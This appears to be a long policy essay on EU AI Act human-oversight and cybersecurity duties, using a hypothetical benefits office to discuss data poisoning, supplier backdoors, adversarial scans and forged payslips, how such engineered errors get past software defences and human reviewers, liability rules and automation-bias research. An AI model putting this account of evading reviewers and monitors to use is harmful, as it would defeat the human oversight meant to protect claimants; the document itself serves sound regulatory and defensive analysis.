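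A high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission notes a stricter rule for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the benefits office installs its system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it could run the system without the Article 14 safeguards for nearly three years after the general date. A private insurer could do the same indefinitely. An unchanged system also gives an attacker more time to learn its weaknesses.

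### What would make "effective" measurable

Article 14 does not state how many wrong recommendations a reviewer should catch, or how to measure how many they do catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can press the override button to verify that it works, but finding out whether reviewers press it at the right moments means giving them cases with known answers and counting their mistakes. The results may differ between offices.

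This leaves a lot to the provider, which normally assesses its own compliance before selling a system like the one in the benefits office. In a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, describes many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems as overly optimistic (EDPS, 2025). It warns that organisations that accept these assumptions uncritically may end up with flawed oversight that harms people.

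A harmonised technical standard could narrow what counts as effective human oversight. Once the Commission publishes such a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the corresponding requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

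By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, which covers the quality management that Article 17 requires of providers. Following this standard creates no presumption that a system meets Article 14.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The drafters first planned a single document on logging, transparency and oversight, then gave oversight its own part, which ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) lists as a new project in March 2026. Germany's standards body published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so it will affect the software more than reviewers'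 daily work. A separate international draft, listed in DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), offers guidance on the same subject.

The headings of the European draft, which DIN publishes, cover the people doing the oversight as well as the technical controls. The draft has clauses on how quickly someone must be able to react, on overload, on how to disregard, override or reverse an output, and on testing for automation bias. The clause on automation bias is the most likely to contain a measurable requirement. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading on the independence of reviewers. No heading mentions attackers or deliberate errors, although a provider could include them under the clause on identifying risk scenarios.

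### AESIA's guide and its forced errors

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a practical guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025), which grew out of a Spanish trial in which companies tested how to comply with the Act. The guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA will update it as standards and the law develop. Its two running examples are a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes aid for families, which closely resembles the benefits office example.

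For the aid system, AESIA recommends telling officials in plain language how accurate the system's predictions are, whether it treats similar families alike, and what it has predicted and decided. An official should validate every proposed amount against the economic and social information collected from the family. AESIA calls this having a human in the loop. For most high-risk uses, it advises against letting the system act and relying on a person's ability to reverse the result later, because the harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo.

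Under this advice, the reviewers in the benefits office would keep signing each claim, with the family's information in front of them. AESIA's guide does not make clear whether "information collected" means the original documents or the figures that the system has extracted from them. If it means the extracted figures, the reviewer would be checking the system's output against data the system itself produced.

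AESIA also wants the system to record both its own proposal and the person's final decision. An office could use these records to calculate how often its reviewers depart from the recommendation. This rate would help identify a reviewer who never disagrees, but it reflects only the errors that people caught or thought they had caught, so the 50 planted approvals would count as agreement.

AESIA comes closest to measuring effectiveness with a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people rely on it too much. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot this, mark it as wrong and enter the correct range. AESIA wants the provider to supply this mode and the deployer to use it before the system goes live and in training.

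Planted errors are a better test of reviewers than a training certificate because they show what reviewers do with a wrong recommendation. AESIA confines the exercise to test environments, since a planted error in live work could lead to a real one, but people who know they are being tested probably look more carefully than usual. The guide sets no pass mark and no number of errors to include, so an office could follow its advice even if reviewers missed half the errors, as long as it analysed the results.

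The error in AESIA's example can also be detected from the file. The proposed amount is inconsistent with the income and needs that the official can see, so a reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find it. Someone who forges a payslip makes the income and the amount agree. A perfect score in forced error mode would therefore show that reviewers catch contradictions, but not how well they perform when an attacker has removed the contradiction.

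AESIA's guide does not discuss deliberate attacks on the systems that people oversee. It opens with the example of an insulin pump whose faulty hardware misreads a patient's blood values, so the system proposes the wrong dose and no doctor checks it. The guide lists cybersecurity among the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems and among the technical documents that providers and deployers should prepare, but gives no advice on what it means for the people who oversee the system.

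The European standards bodies have split the subject in the same way. Their draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers inputs designed to make a model err, and a separate document covers human oversight. iTeh's catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives January 2027 as the expected publication date. A provider's security engineers could work from the first document and its interface designers from the second. Unless somebody connects the two, the engineers may count on the reviewer to catch whatever gets past them, and the designers may give that reviewer a screen built for accidental errors.

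## The duty to withstand attacks, and liability when one succeeds

The AI Act covers attackers in Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not in Article 14, on human oversight. Under paragraph 5, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work or what they produce by exploiting weaknesses. The provider must build in both this resilience and the means of oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, a page in the non-profit's online copy of the Act, lists the same starting dates that apply to Article 14.

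### The attacks that Article 15 names

Paragraph 4 covers accidents: systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires technical solutions that, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack.

Most of the attacks on the benefits office are on the list. Planting false records about one employer in the archive of past claims is data poisoning. Model poisoning targets a model's pre-trained components, so it would include a backdoor that a supplier's employee planted. The altered scan is an adversarial example. The list also includes confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. These don't change any recommendations, so a reviewer has no error to catch, though an attacker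 may later use what they learn.

Article 15(5) probably doesn't cover the forged payslip. The software correctly reads the forgery and applies its rule, so the forger has exploited the office's trust in a document rather than a vulnerability in the system. If that is right, Article 15 doesn't protect the office against this kind of fraud, and its reviewers have to detect it by other means.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also leaves some doubt about insiders. The supplier's employee had permission to work on the model, so a court might hesitate to call them a third party. But a rule on poisoned components would achieve little if it ignored the people who make them, so a broader reading that includes insiders seems better. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 76* page calls the attackers "malicious third parties", which doesn't settle the point. Under the recital, providers should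 also consider the ordinary computer systems on which the AI runs, so protecting the training archive from someone with a stolen password is the provider's responsibility too.

### How much resilience is enough

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but does not quantify it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the article with machine learning research and found several gaps. One is that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors but simply "resilient" to attacks. Read literally, this requires best efforts against a blurred scan but complete success against an attacker, which nobody can achieve because attackers adapt to each defence. The word "appropriate" in paragraph 1 presumably limits the duty, but it is unclear how far.

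Another gap is that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures. Many useful defences against poisoning are organisational, such as a rule that two employees must approve any change to the training archive. Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act does not define "model flaws", the last item on the list of attacks. They add that the Act regulates whole systems, while most security research tests models. In the benefits office, the model is one part of a system that also scans documents, extracts figures and displays them to a reviewer. A provider could show that its model resists tampering and still leave the extraction step open to attack.

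Providers therefore have to choose their own measure of success. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a blank where the provider enters the thresholds that indicate an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Another item covers how security measures affect the Act's other requirements. This is useful because a provider that hides the details of its model from attackers may also hide them from reviewers.

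The draft standard prEN 18282, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), should narrow the choice. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each. It also covers threats to generative AI, such as instructions hidden in a document for the system to follow. Further clauses deal with testing, including what testers should assume the attacker knows and which results are acceptable. The draft's scope includes organisational solutions, which partly closes the second gap.

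One clause covers the instructions for use, which the benefits office must follow when it organises its reviewers. Providers could use these instructions to tell reviewers what tampering might look like on the screen, which neither Article 14 nor the draft standard on oversight clearly requires. How useful this would be depends on the final text.

CEN-CENELEC state that no measure can eliminate every risk and that the standard does not replace human oversight. If a security technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Providers have an incentive to choose human review, because they can write it into the manual and leave the office to pay for it. The draft's principles do not rule this out.

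The draft was open for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If it becomes a harmonised standard, following it will create a presumption of compliance with Article 15. *The risk of unreliable standards* criticises this dependence on standards, arguing that they protect against attacks only if they are up to date, comprehensive and trustworthy. Standards can become outdated because revisions take years, while attackers can change their methods within hours.

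### Whether an attack counts as use or misuse

Human oversight under Article 14(2) must address risks that arise when someone uses the system for its intended purpose or under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If an outsider's attack is neither, a provider can comply with Article 14 without considering tampering when it designs the reviewer's screen.

There are good reasons to think that foreseeable misuse does not include attacks. Article 3(13), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes misuse as use of the system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or interaction with other systems. The office uses the claims software, while a claimant only sends in documents, and somebody who poisoned the archive two years ago has never used the software. The concept of foreseeable misuse comes from product safety law, where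 it typically covers people who take shortcuts or use a tool for the wrong job. The Act also has a separate paragraph for outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". Parliament and the Council would hardly have needed it if they already regarded attacks as misuse.

The argument that Article 14(2) covers attacks doesn't depend on the word "misuse". When the benefits office scores a claim with an altered scan, it is using the system exactly as the provider intended. The wrongful decision is a risk that emerges during that use, and Article 14(2) doesn't specify what must cause the risk. It also gives priority to risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements of the same section of the Act, including the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. An attack that gets past the cybersecurity measures is a clear example of such a risk.

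Two other texts support this reading, though neither is binding. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page says that, for products also covered by the EU's general law on the security of digital products, the risk assessment should cover data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. This links attacks to one of the harms that human oversight exists to prevent. CEN-CENELEC also list foreseeable misuse as a factor in judging resilience to unauthorised third parties.

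The reading that includes attacks seems stronger, at least if the system is in ordinary use when the error occurs. The argument about Article 15 shows that attacks are not misuse, but it doesn't show that they fall outside intended use. No court has decided the point. Even if a court adopted this reading, the provider would only have to offer proportionate oversight measures, and it could still argue that the 50 wrongful approvals threaten nobody's rights.

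### Which attacks reach the reviewer

If human oversight exists to address the risks that remain after technical defences, the reviewer receives the attacks those defences missed. These can be much harder to spot than the average attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the 50 engineered errors in the benefits office are the ones that got past the software, out of 500 attempts in a month. Of the 500 attempts, 400 are crude and 100 are subtle. The software's defences stop nearly all the crude ones and a little over half the subtle ones. A reviewer can spot 80 per cent of crude attempts and 5 per cent of subtle ones.

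| | Attempts | Stopped by the software | Reach a reviewer | Caught by a reviewer | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 400 | 390 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Subtle | 100 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Total | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Of the 500 attempts, the software lets through 50, and the reviewers catch only 20 per cent of those, so 40 succeed. An office that tested its reviewers on a fair sample of all 500 would find that they catch 65 per cent, or 325. If it applied the resulting 35 per cent miss rate to the 50 attacks that get past the software, it would expect only about 18 to succeed. That calculation treats the two failure rates as independent, but attacks that are hard for the software to detect are also hard for the reviewers.

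Checking the office's records would not correct the mistake either. Eight of the ten attacks that reviewers caught were crude, so a manager who studied only the caught cases would conclude that the office faces clumsy attackers and that its reviewers are good at stopping them.

The result changes if the software and the reviewer have different weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues observe that adversarial changes are often difficult or even impossible for human overseers to detect, but a reviewer can sometimes catch the resulting error without detecting the change. If all 40 subtle attacks were altered scans that still showed an income of 2,900 euros to a human reader, a reviewer who opened them could catch most of the 40 without knowing that anyone had altered the files. Human review is therefore most useful as a second layer when the reviewer works from something other than what the software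 used.

### Who answers when both layers fail

An engineered error can get through even when the reviewer opened every document and followed the manual. The attacker is the obvious person to hold responsible, and in a benefits case can face prosecution and a demand to repay the money. But an attacker who used a stolen identity may be impossible to find, and the loss then stays with the office or the claimant unless the law assigns it to someone else.

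Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines for providers that breach their duties, including those under Articles 14 and 15, and for deployers that breach Article 26. The maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Each member state decides whether and how much its own public bodies can be fined, so in some countries the benefits office may face no fine.

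These fines punish a breach, and a successful attack is not in itself a breach. If the provider took appropriate measures and a new kind of attack defeated them, it has complied with Article 15. The fines also go to the state, so a claimant who went without income for three months because someone tampered with the system receives nothing from them.

Article 82 of the GDPR requires organisations to compensate people for damage they cause by breaching data protection law. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered in case C-340/21 how this liability applies when a third party causes the damage. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people. One of the people affected claimed about 510 euros in compensation for the fear that somebody would misuse the data.

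The Court held that a successful attack does not prove that the agency's security was inadequate. But the agency has to prove that its measures were appropriate. It does not escape liability merely because outsiders did the damage, and must show that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. National judges have to examine the measures themselves and whether they suited the risks.

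That case concerned a leak rather than a wrong decision, but the GDPR's security duty also covers the unlawful alteration of personal data. If an attacker changed a claimant's recorded income from 900 to 2,900 euros and the office refused the claim, the claimant could argue that the office has to prove its security was adequate. This argument is harder to make if the record was correct and a poisoned model produced the wrong result. Either way, the office would probably cite its reviewers as a safeguard, and a judge would then have to consider what the reviewers could see. Review by someone who saw only the altered figure would be weak evidence of good security.

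The office also cannot easily blame the reviewer. In case C-741/21, a German legal database company had kept sending a lawyer advertising after he objected, and said that an employee had not followed instructions. The Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot avoid liability just by pointing to the failure of someone acting under its authority.

None of this helps with the wrongful approvals, where the office itself is the victim. Its claim against the provider depends mostly on their contract, and software contracts often cap the supplier's liability.

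### Injury, lost money and the new product liability rules

Product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, will cover some engineered errors better. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts consider a product's security when deciding whether it is defective.

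Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. An attacker might, for instance, make the software of the insulin pump in AESIA's guide propose a dangerous dose, which a nurse then approves. If the vulnerability made the pump defective, the manufacturer owes the injured patient full compensation. The nurse's failure to notice is also a third party's omission, so it doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital.

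The position is different if patients check the doses themselves. The directive allows courts to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A manufacturer could argue that the patient pressed "confirm" without reading the screen. That argument would be weak if the screen showed a plausible dose and a false blood value, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to ask patients for confirmation.

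A victim still has to prove a defect, and a successful attack doesn't prove one. Courts must presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Article 15 of the AI Act could be such a requirement, but it doesn't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. Someone injured by a pump sold in 2027 would have to rely on the security rules in medical device law. Manufacturers may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that would suit a novel attack.

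The bigger limit for public benefits is that the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a claimant who was wrongly refused 900 euros a month cannot use it to recover the money, and neither can someone who lost a loan or a job.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The relevant breaches included failures of human oversight and of cybersecurity. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

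The proposal might have done little for the claimant in the benefits office anyway. One of its recitals said there was no need to cover damage that followed from a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice, because the Commission reasoned that such damage could be traced back to a human act. When the error was engineered, tracing the damage this way leads only to a reviewer who did what the manual required.

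### The reviewer as a crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this kind of problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In these cases, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the controls had sent the command to close. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them. A reviewer whose screen shows an income of 900 euros instead of the 2,900 on the payslip is in a similar position, except that someone has caused the false reading on purpose.

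European rules mostly place liability on organisations rather than on the individual reviewer. The AI Act fines organisations such as providers and deployers, the GDPR makes the controller (the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data) pay, and the Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer pay. National law often protects the individual as well. In Germany, the state compensates people for an official's breach of duty and can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence, so a reviewer who followed the manual would not have to repay it.

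The worry is more convincing where those rules do not apply. A wrongly refused claimant who wants compensation for a purely financial loss may have to prove that somebody was at fault. Any mistake by the provider is hidden in training data that the claimant cannot inspect, whereas the reviewer's signature is on the decision. An employer can also discipline a reviewer, or quietly move them to other work, without any court deciding who was to blame. Elish was concerned with moral blame as much as legal liability, and no EU rule allocates moral blame.

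Criminal liability can also fall on the human operator and not the company. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so her case is little guide to how the law would treat a reviewer who paid attention. It does suggest that a reviewer's liability may depend heavily on being able to prove that attention afterwards.

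A provider can also shift responsibility towards the office through the instructions for use. If these tell reviewers to compare every extracted figure with the original document, but the office gives them 12 minutes per claim, any missed discrepancy looks like the office's breach of Article 26. The office can then blame the reviewer by pointing to its own internal rules, which repeat the instruction. Each step is consistent with the rules on paper, but the reviewer had no say in the workload.

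The reviewer's best protection is a record of what the screen displayed when they signed. If the office keeps its logs only for the required six months and discovers the attack after that, the reviewer's signature may be the only evidence left.

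## Automation bias and what awareness of it can correct

Suppose the logs show that a reviewer had the altered payslip on screen, with an income that contradicted the system's figure, and signed anyway. The usual explanation is automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act tries to counter by making reviewers aware of it. How much this helps depends on why the reviewer missed the error, and trusting the system too much is only one possible reason.

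### How psychologists and the AI Act define automation bias

People with automation bias rely too much on a machine and discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice. For example, a benefits reviewer might approve a claim because the system recommends it, although the payslip shows too high an income. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, such as when a caseworker passes a fraudulent application because the fraud software raised no alarm.

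Psychologists mostly explain both in terms of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew together studies from aviation, medicine and the military and concluded that people who work with automation direct their limited attention elsewhere. For a reviewer with 40 claims a day, a system that is nearly always right makes checking feel like a poor use of time.

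Article 14(4)(b) describes automation bias as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a high-risk system's output. This is broader than the psychologists' concept in one way, because a reviewer who signs everything unread is relying automatically even if every recommendation is right. It may also be narrower, because it refers to output, and a court might not regard the absence of a fraud alert as output. More importantly, psychologists use their definition to measure what people do, while the Act only requires that people can "remain aware" of the tendency, which they can do and still give in to it.

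### Laux and Ruschemeier on the awareness duty

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier observe that Article 14 appears to be the first EU provision to mention a cognitive bias (a systematic error in human thinking), and that the Act names no other cognitive bias. The legislative history does not explain why lawmakers singled out automation bias. The Commission included the term in its first draft in April 2021, and a European Parliament opinion referred to experiments on the problem, but the final recitals do not.

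Reviewers have other biases too, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes as long as machines do not gain the power to decide. That choice would give providers an incentive to design systems that encourage reviewers to overrule the AI too often. In the benefits office, excessive overruling could stop a few more engineered approvals, but reviewers would also wrongly refuse honest claimants.

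The duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list interface design, tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, the complexity of the task and the social environment. The office using the system controls the workload and how managers react to an override. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent and supported staff, as also obliging deployers to make reviewers aware of the bias. The research on individual causes is less settled than their list might suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the findings on time pressure as ambiguous.

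Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will think they can meet the duty just by putting a warning in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so somebody has to check whether the warning changes anything.

The duty would be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. If a regulator wanted to fine the provider because a reviewer approved one of the 50 engineered claims, that single approval would not show whether the reviewer had trusted the machine too much, misread a number or judged sensibly on false evidence. Researchers usually establish bias from many decisions, often in experiments, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that recreating an office's working conditions for a court case would cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine those conditions and look, for example, at the times of signatures. Forty approvals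 ten seconds apart would be strong evidence that the reviewer was not reading the claims.

Calling a decision biased also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80 per cent of the best-placed group's. If a company interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent, yet the person overseeing the system may still judge the process fair. The real income behind an altered payslip is a fact and not open to such disagreement, but the office may learn it only after somebody discovers the attack.

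Some providers can avoid the awareness duty through the Article 6(3) exemption, which covers some systems that check work a person has already finished. The provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies before selling it, without prior review by an authority. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may defer to a system meant only to support them, and that it's unclear how anyone could prove otherwise. They propose requiring providers to check for automation bias before they can claim the exemption.

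Laux and Ruschemeier thought an amendment to the Act unlikely, so they want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including every relevant bias. The duty would then change as the evidence changed. Ideally, each oversight arrangement would be tested for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose that cost on every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. Either way, the standard would have the same gaps as the research, and few researchers have tested reviewers against an opponent who is trying to fool them.

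### Not looking, not seeing and not acting

A reviewer may approve an engineered error because they never look at the evidence that would reveal it. They may look carefully and find nothing, because everything they can see matches a genuine claim. Or they may notice the problem and approve the claim anyway, because they lack the authority to refuse it or fear the consequences. Automation bias explains only the first of these failures.

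One way to tell these failures apart is to imagine a colleague with the same screen, time and knowledge who doesn't trust the system. If that colleague would have caught the error, the reviewer probably missed it because they trusted the system too much. If the colleague would have missed it too, awareness of automation bias could not have helped.

This test settles some borderline cases. A reviewer might open the altered scan, read 2,900 euros where the system recorded 900, and assume that the system must have applied some deduction. This is automation bias, because a distrustful colleague would have stopped the claim. The reviewer looked at the scan, but looking has to include giving the evidence its proper weight.

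Whether a distrustful reviewer catches an error caused by a backdoor depends on the rest of the file, because the trigger phrase would mean nothing to them. They would still refuse the claim if the payslip showed too high an income, but not if the payslip was forged as well.

The test gives a less clear answer when the scan is three clicks away and the reviewer has 12 minutes for the whole claim, because a distrustful colleague might skip the scan too. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, people corrected wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI less often if correcting them took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Either effort or trust can lead a reviewer to skip the scan, and the signature on the claim does not show which one did.

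Reviewers may also stop checking out of fear. If a manager demands a written justification for every override, a reviewer may stop opening scans because finding a discrepancy only makes trouble. In the logs, this would look like automation bias, but training on automation bias would not change the manager's rule.

### When following the system is reasonable

Relying on a machine is not a bias in itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits system is right on 99 of every 100 ordinary claims, and that a reviewer judging the same claims alone would be right on 95. Without any attacks, following every recommendation would produce 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 claims, and ignoring them all would produce 500. If the system and the reviewer make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 590 claims, and the system is right on 495 of those, or 84 per cent. A reviewer with only a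 vague doubt should therefore usually defer to the system.

Now suppose that 50 of the 10,000 claims contain engineered errors, and that the reviewer can judge these as well as any other claim. The reviewer and the system then disagree on about 635 claims, and the system is still right on 78 per cent of them. Always deferring to the system leads to about 150 wrong decisions, including all 50 engineered errors, compared with 500 if the reviewer always overrules it when they disagree.

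A policy that is sensible on average can therefore help an attacker, because the system's 99 per cent record comes from ordinary claims. Suppose 30 of the 50 engineered claims name the same employer, as do 60 ordinary claims. The system gets about 59 of those 90 right, or 66 per cent. Its accuracy over the whole month falls only from 99 to 98.5 per cent, and the office could not measure even that drop without knowing the right answers. Reviewers should trust the system only as far as it is reliable on the kind of claim they are reviewing, but only the attacker knows which kind each claim is.

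Reviewers do better by checking particular facts than by weighing their general judgement against the system's. If a reviewer and the system disagree about whether a couple counts as one household, the system's record of accuracy is a good reason to defer to it. But that record does not matter when a scanned document shows 2,900 euros and the screen shows 900, because anyone can see that one of the figures is wrong.

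Such a check can be worthwhile even if attacks are rare. Suppose that 20 of the 50 engineered errors are altered scans, that opening a scan takes a minute, and that a reviewer's time costs 50 cents a minute. Opening all 10,000 scans costs 5,000 euros a month. If each wrongful approval pays out 900 euros a month, the check prevents 18,000 euros in wrongful payments in the first month. But the reviewer has to spend the extra time and doesn't receive any of the savings. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that explains over-reliance as the result of weighing costs and benefits in this way. A reviewer with a daily target can have good personal reasons to skip a check that the office should want, and knowing about automation bias won't change those reasons.

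### What warnings, training and new screens have changed

Awareness measures have reduced the influence of bad AI output in some experiments, mainly when the measures described a specific trick. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some participants saw a short warning that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60), without significantly reducing their trust in generative AI in general.

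This preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, is the best evidence that awareness helps people resist deliberate manipulation. But people can resist persuasion by keeping their existing opinion, while a benefits reviewer starts with no opinion about a claim and has to find the few bad recommendations among thousands of good ones.

Disclaimers and direct warnings can fail to correct automation bias. In an exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took a routine disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more, while others seemed not to notice the disclaimers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even though researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

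Training has to teach people what to look for. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that earlier courses on spotting AI-generated pictures improved people's judgement but often made them more suspicious of genuine pictures too. In the new study, brief training by experts on typical flaws in AI images improved intelligence analysts' accuracy on real images. This is closer than most of the research to the problem of the forged payslip, because the evidence itself may be fake, but the analysts had no machine recommendation to resist.

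General courses on AI offer much less assurance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not prevent the errors from lowering the doctors' scores.

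Changing what doctors saw on the screen worked better in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

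The traffic light reminded doctors of their bias and also gave them a second opinion on each case, because Qazi and colleagues calculated its colour from the average rating of three AI models from different families. The researchers had tampered only with the recommendation. If an attacker altered the medical record instead, all three models could rely on the same false record, and the light could show green.

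A clearer display does not always make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a screen built to show a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such a screen in the benefits office might make reviewers more confident in the 50 planted approvals.

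Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts automatic acceptance, for instance by making people commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that this has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in single-decision tasks. It also cites a study with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of AI on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In another set of studies, with 731 participants, explanations helped only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Comparing two income figures easily meets that condition, but verifying an invented employer probably doesn't.

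### Professionals who saw wrong or discriminatory advice

Over-reliance is not universal, and it may be weaker at work than in the laboratory. Nine studies covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their own job. People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy West Point with the general public and found that 3.9 per cent of the cadets and 9.0 per cent of the public followed incorrect advice. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was more common.

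In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Every participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These users still followed it as readily as the others followed the fair one, and their choices shifted against women and Italians.

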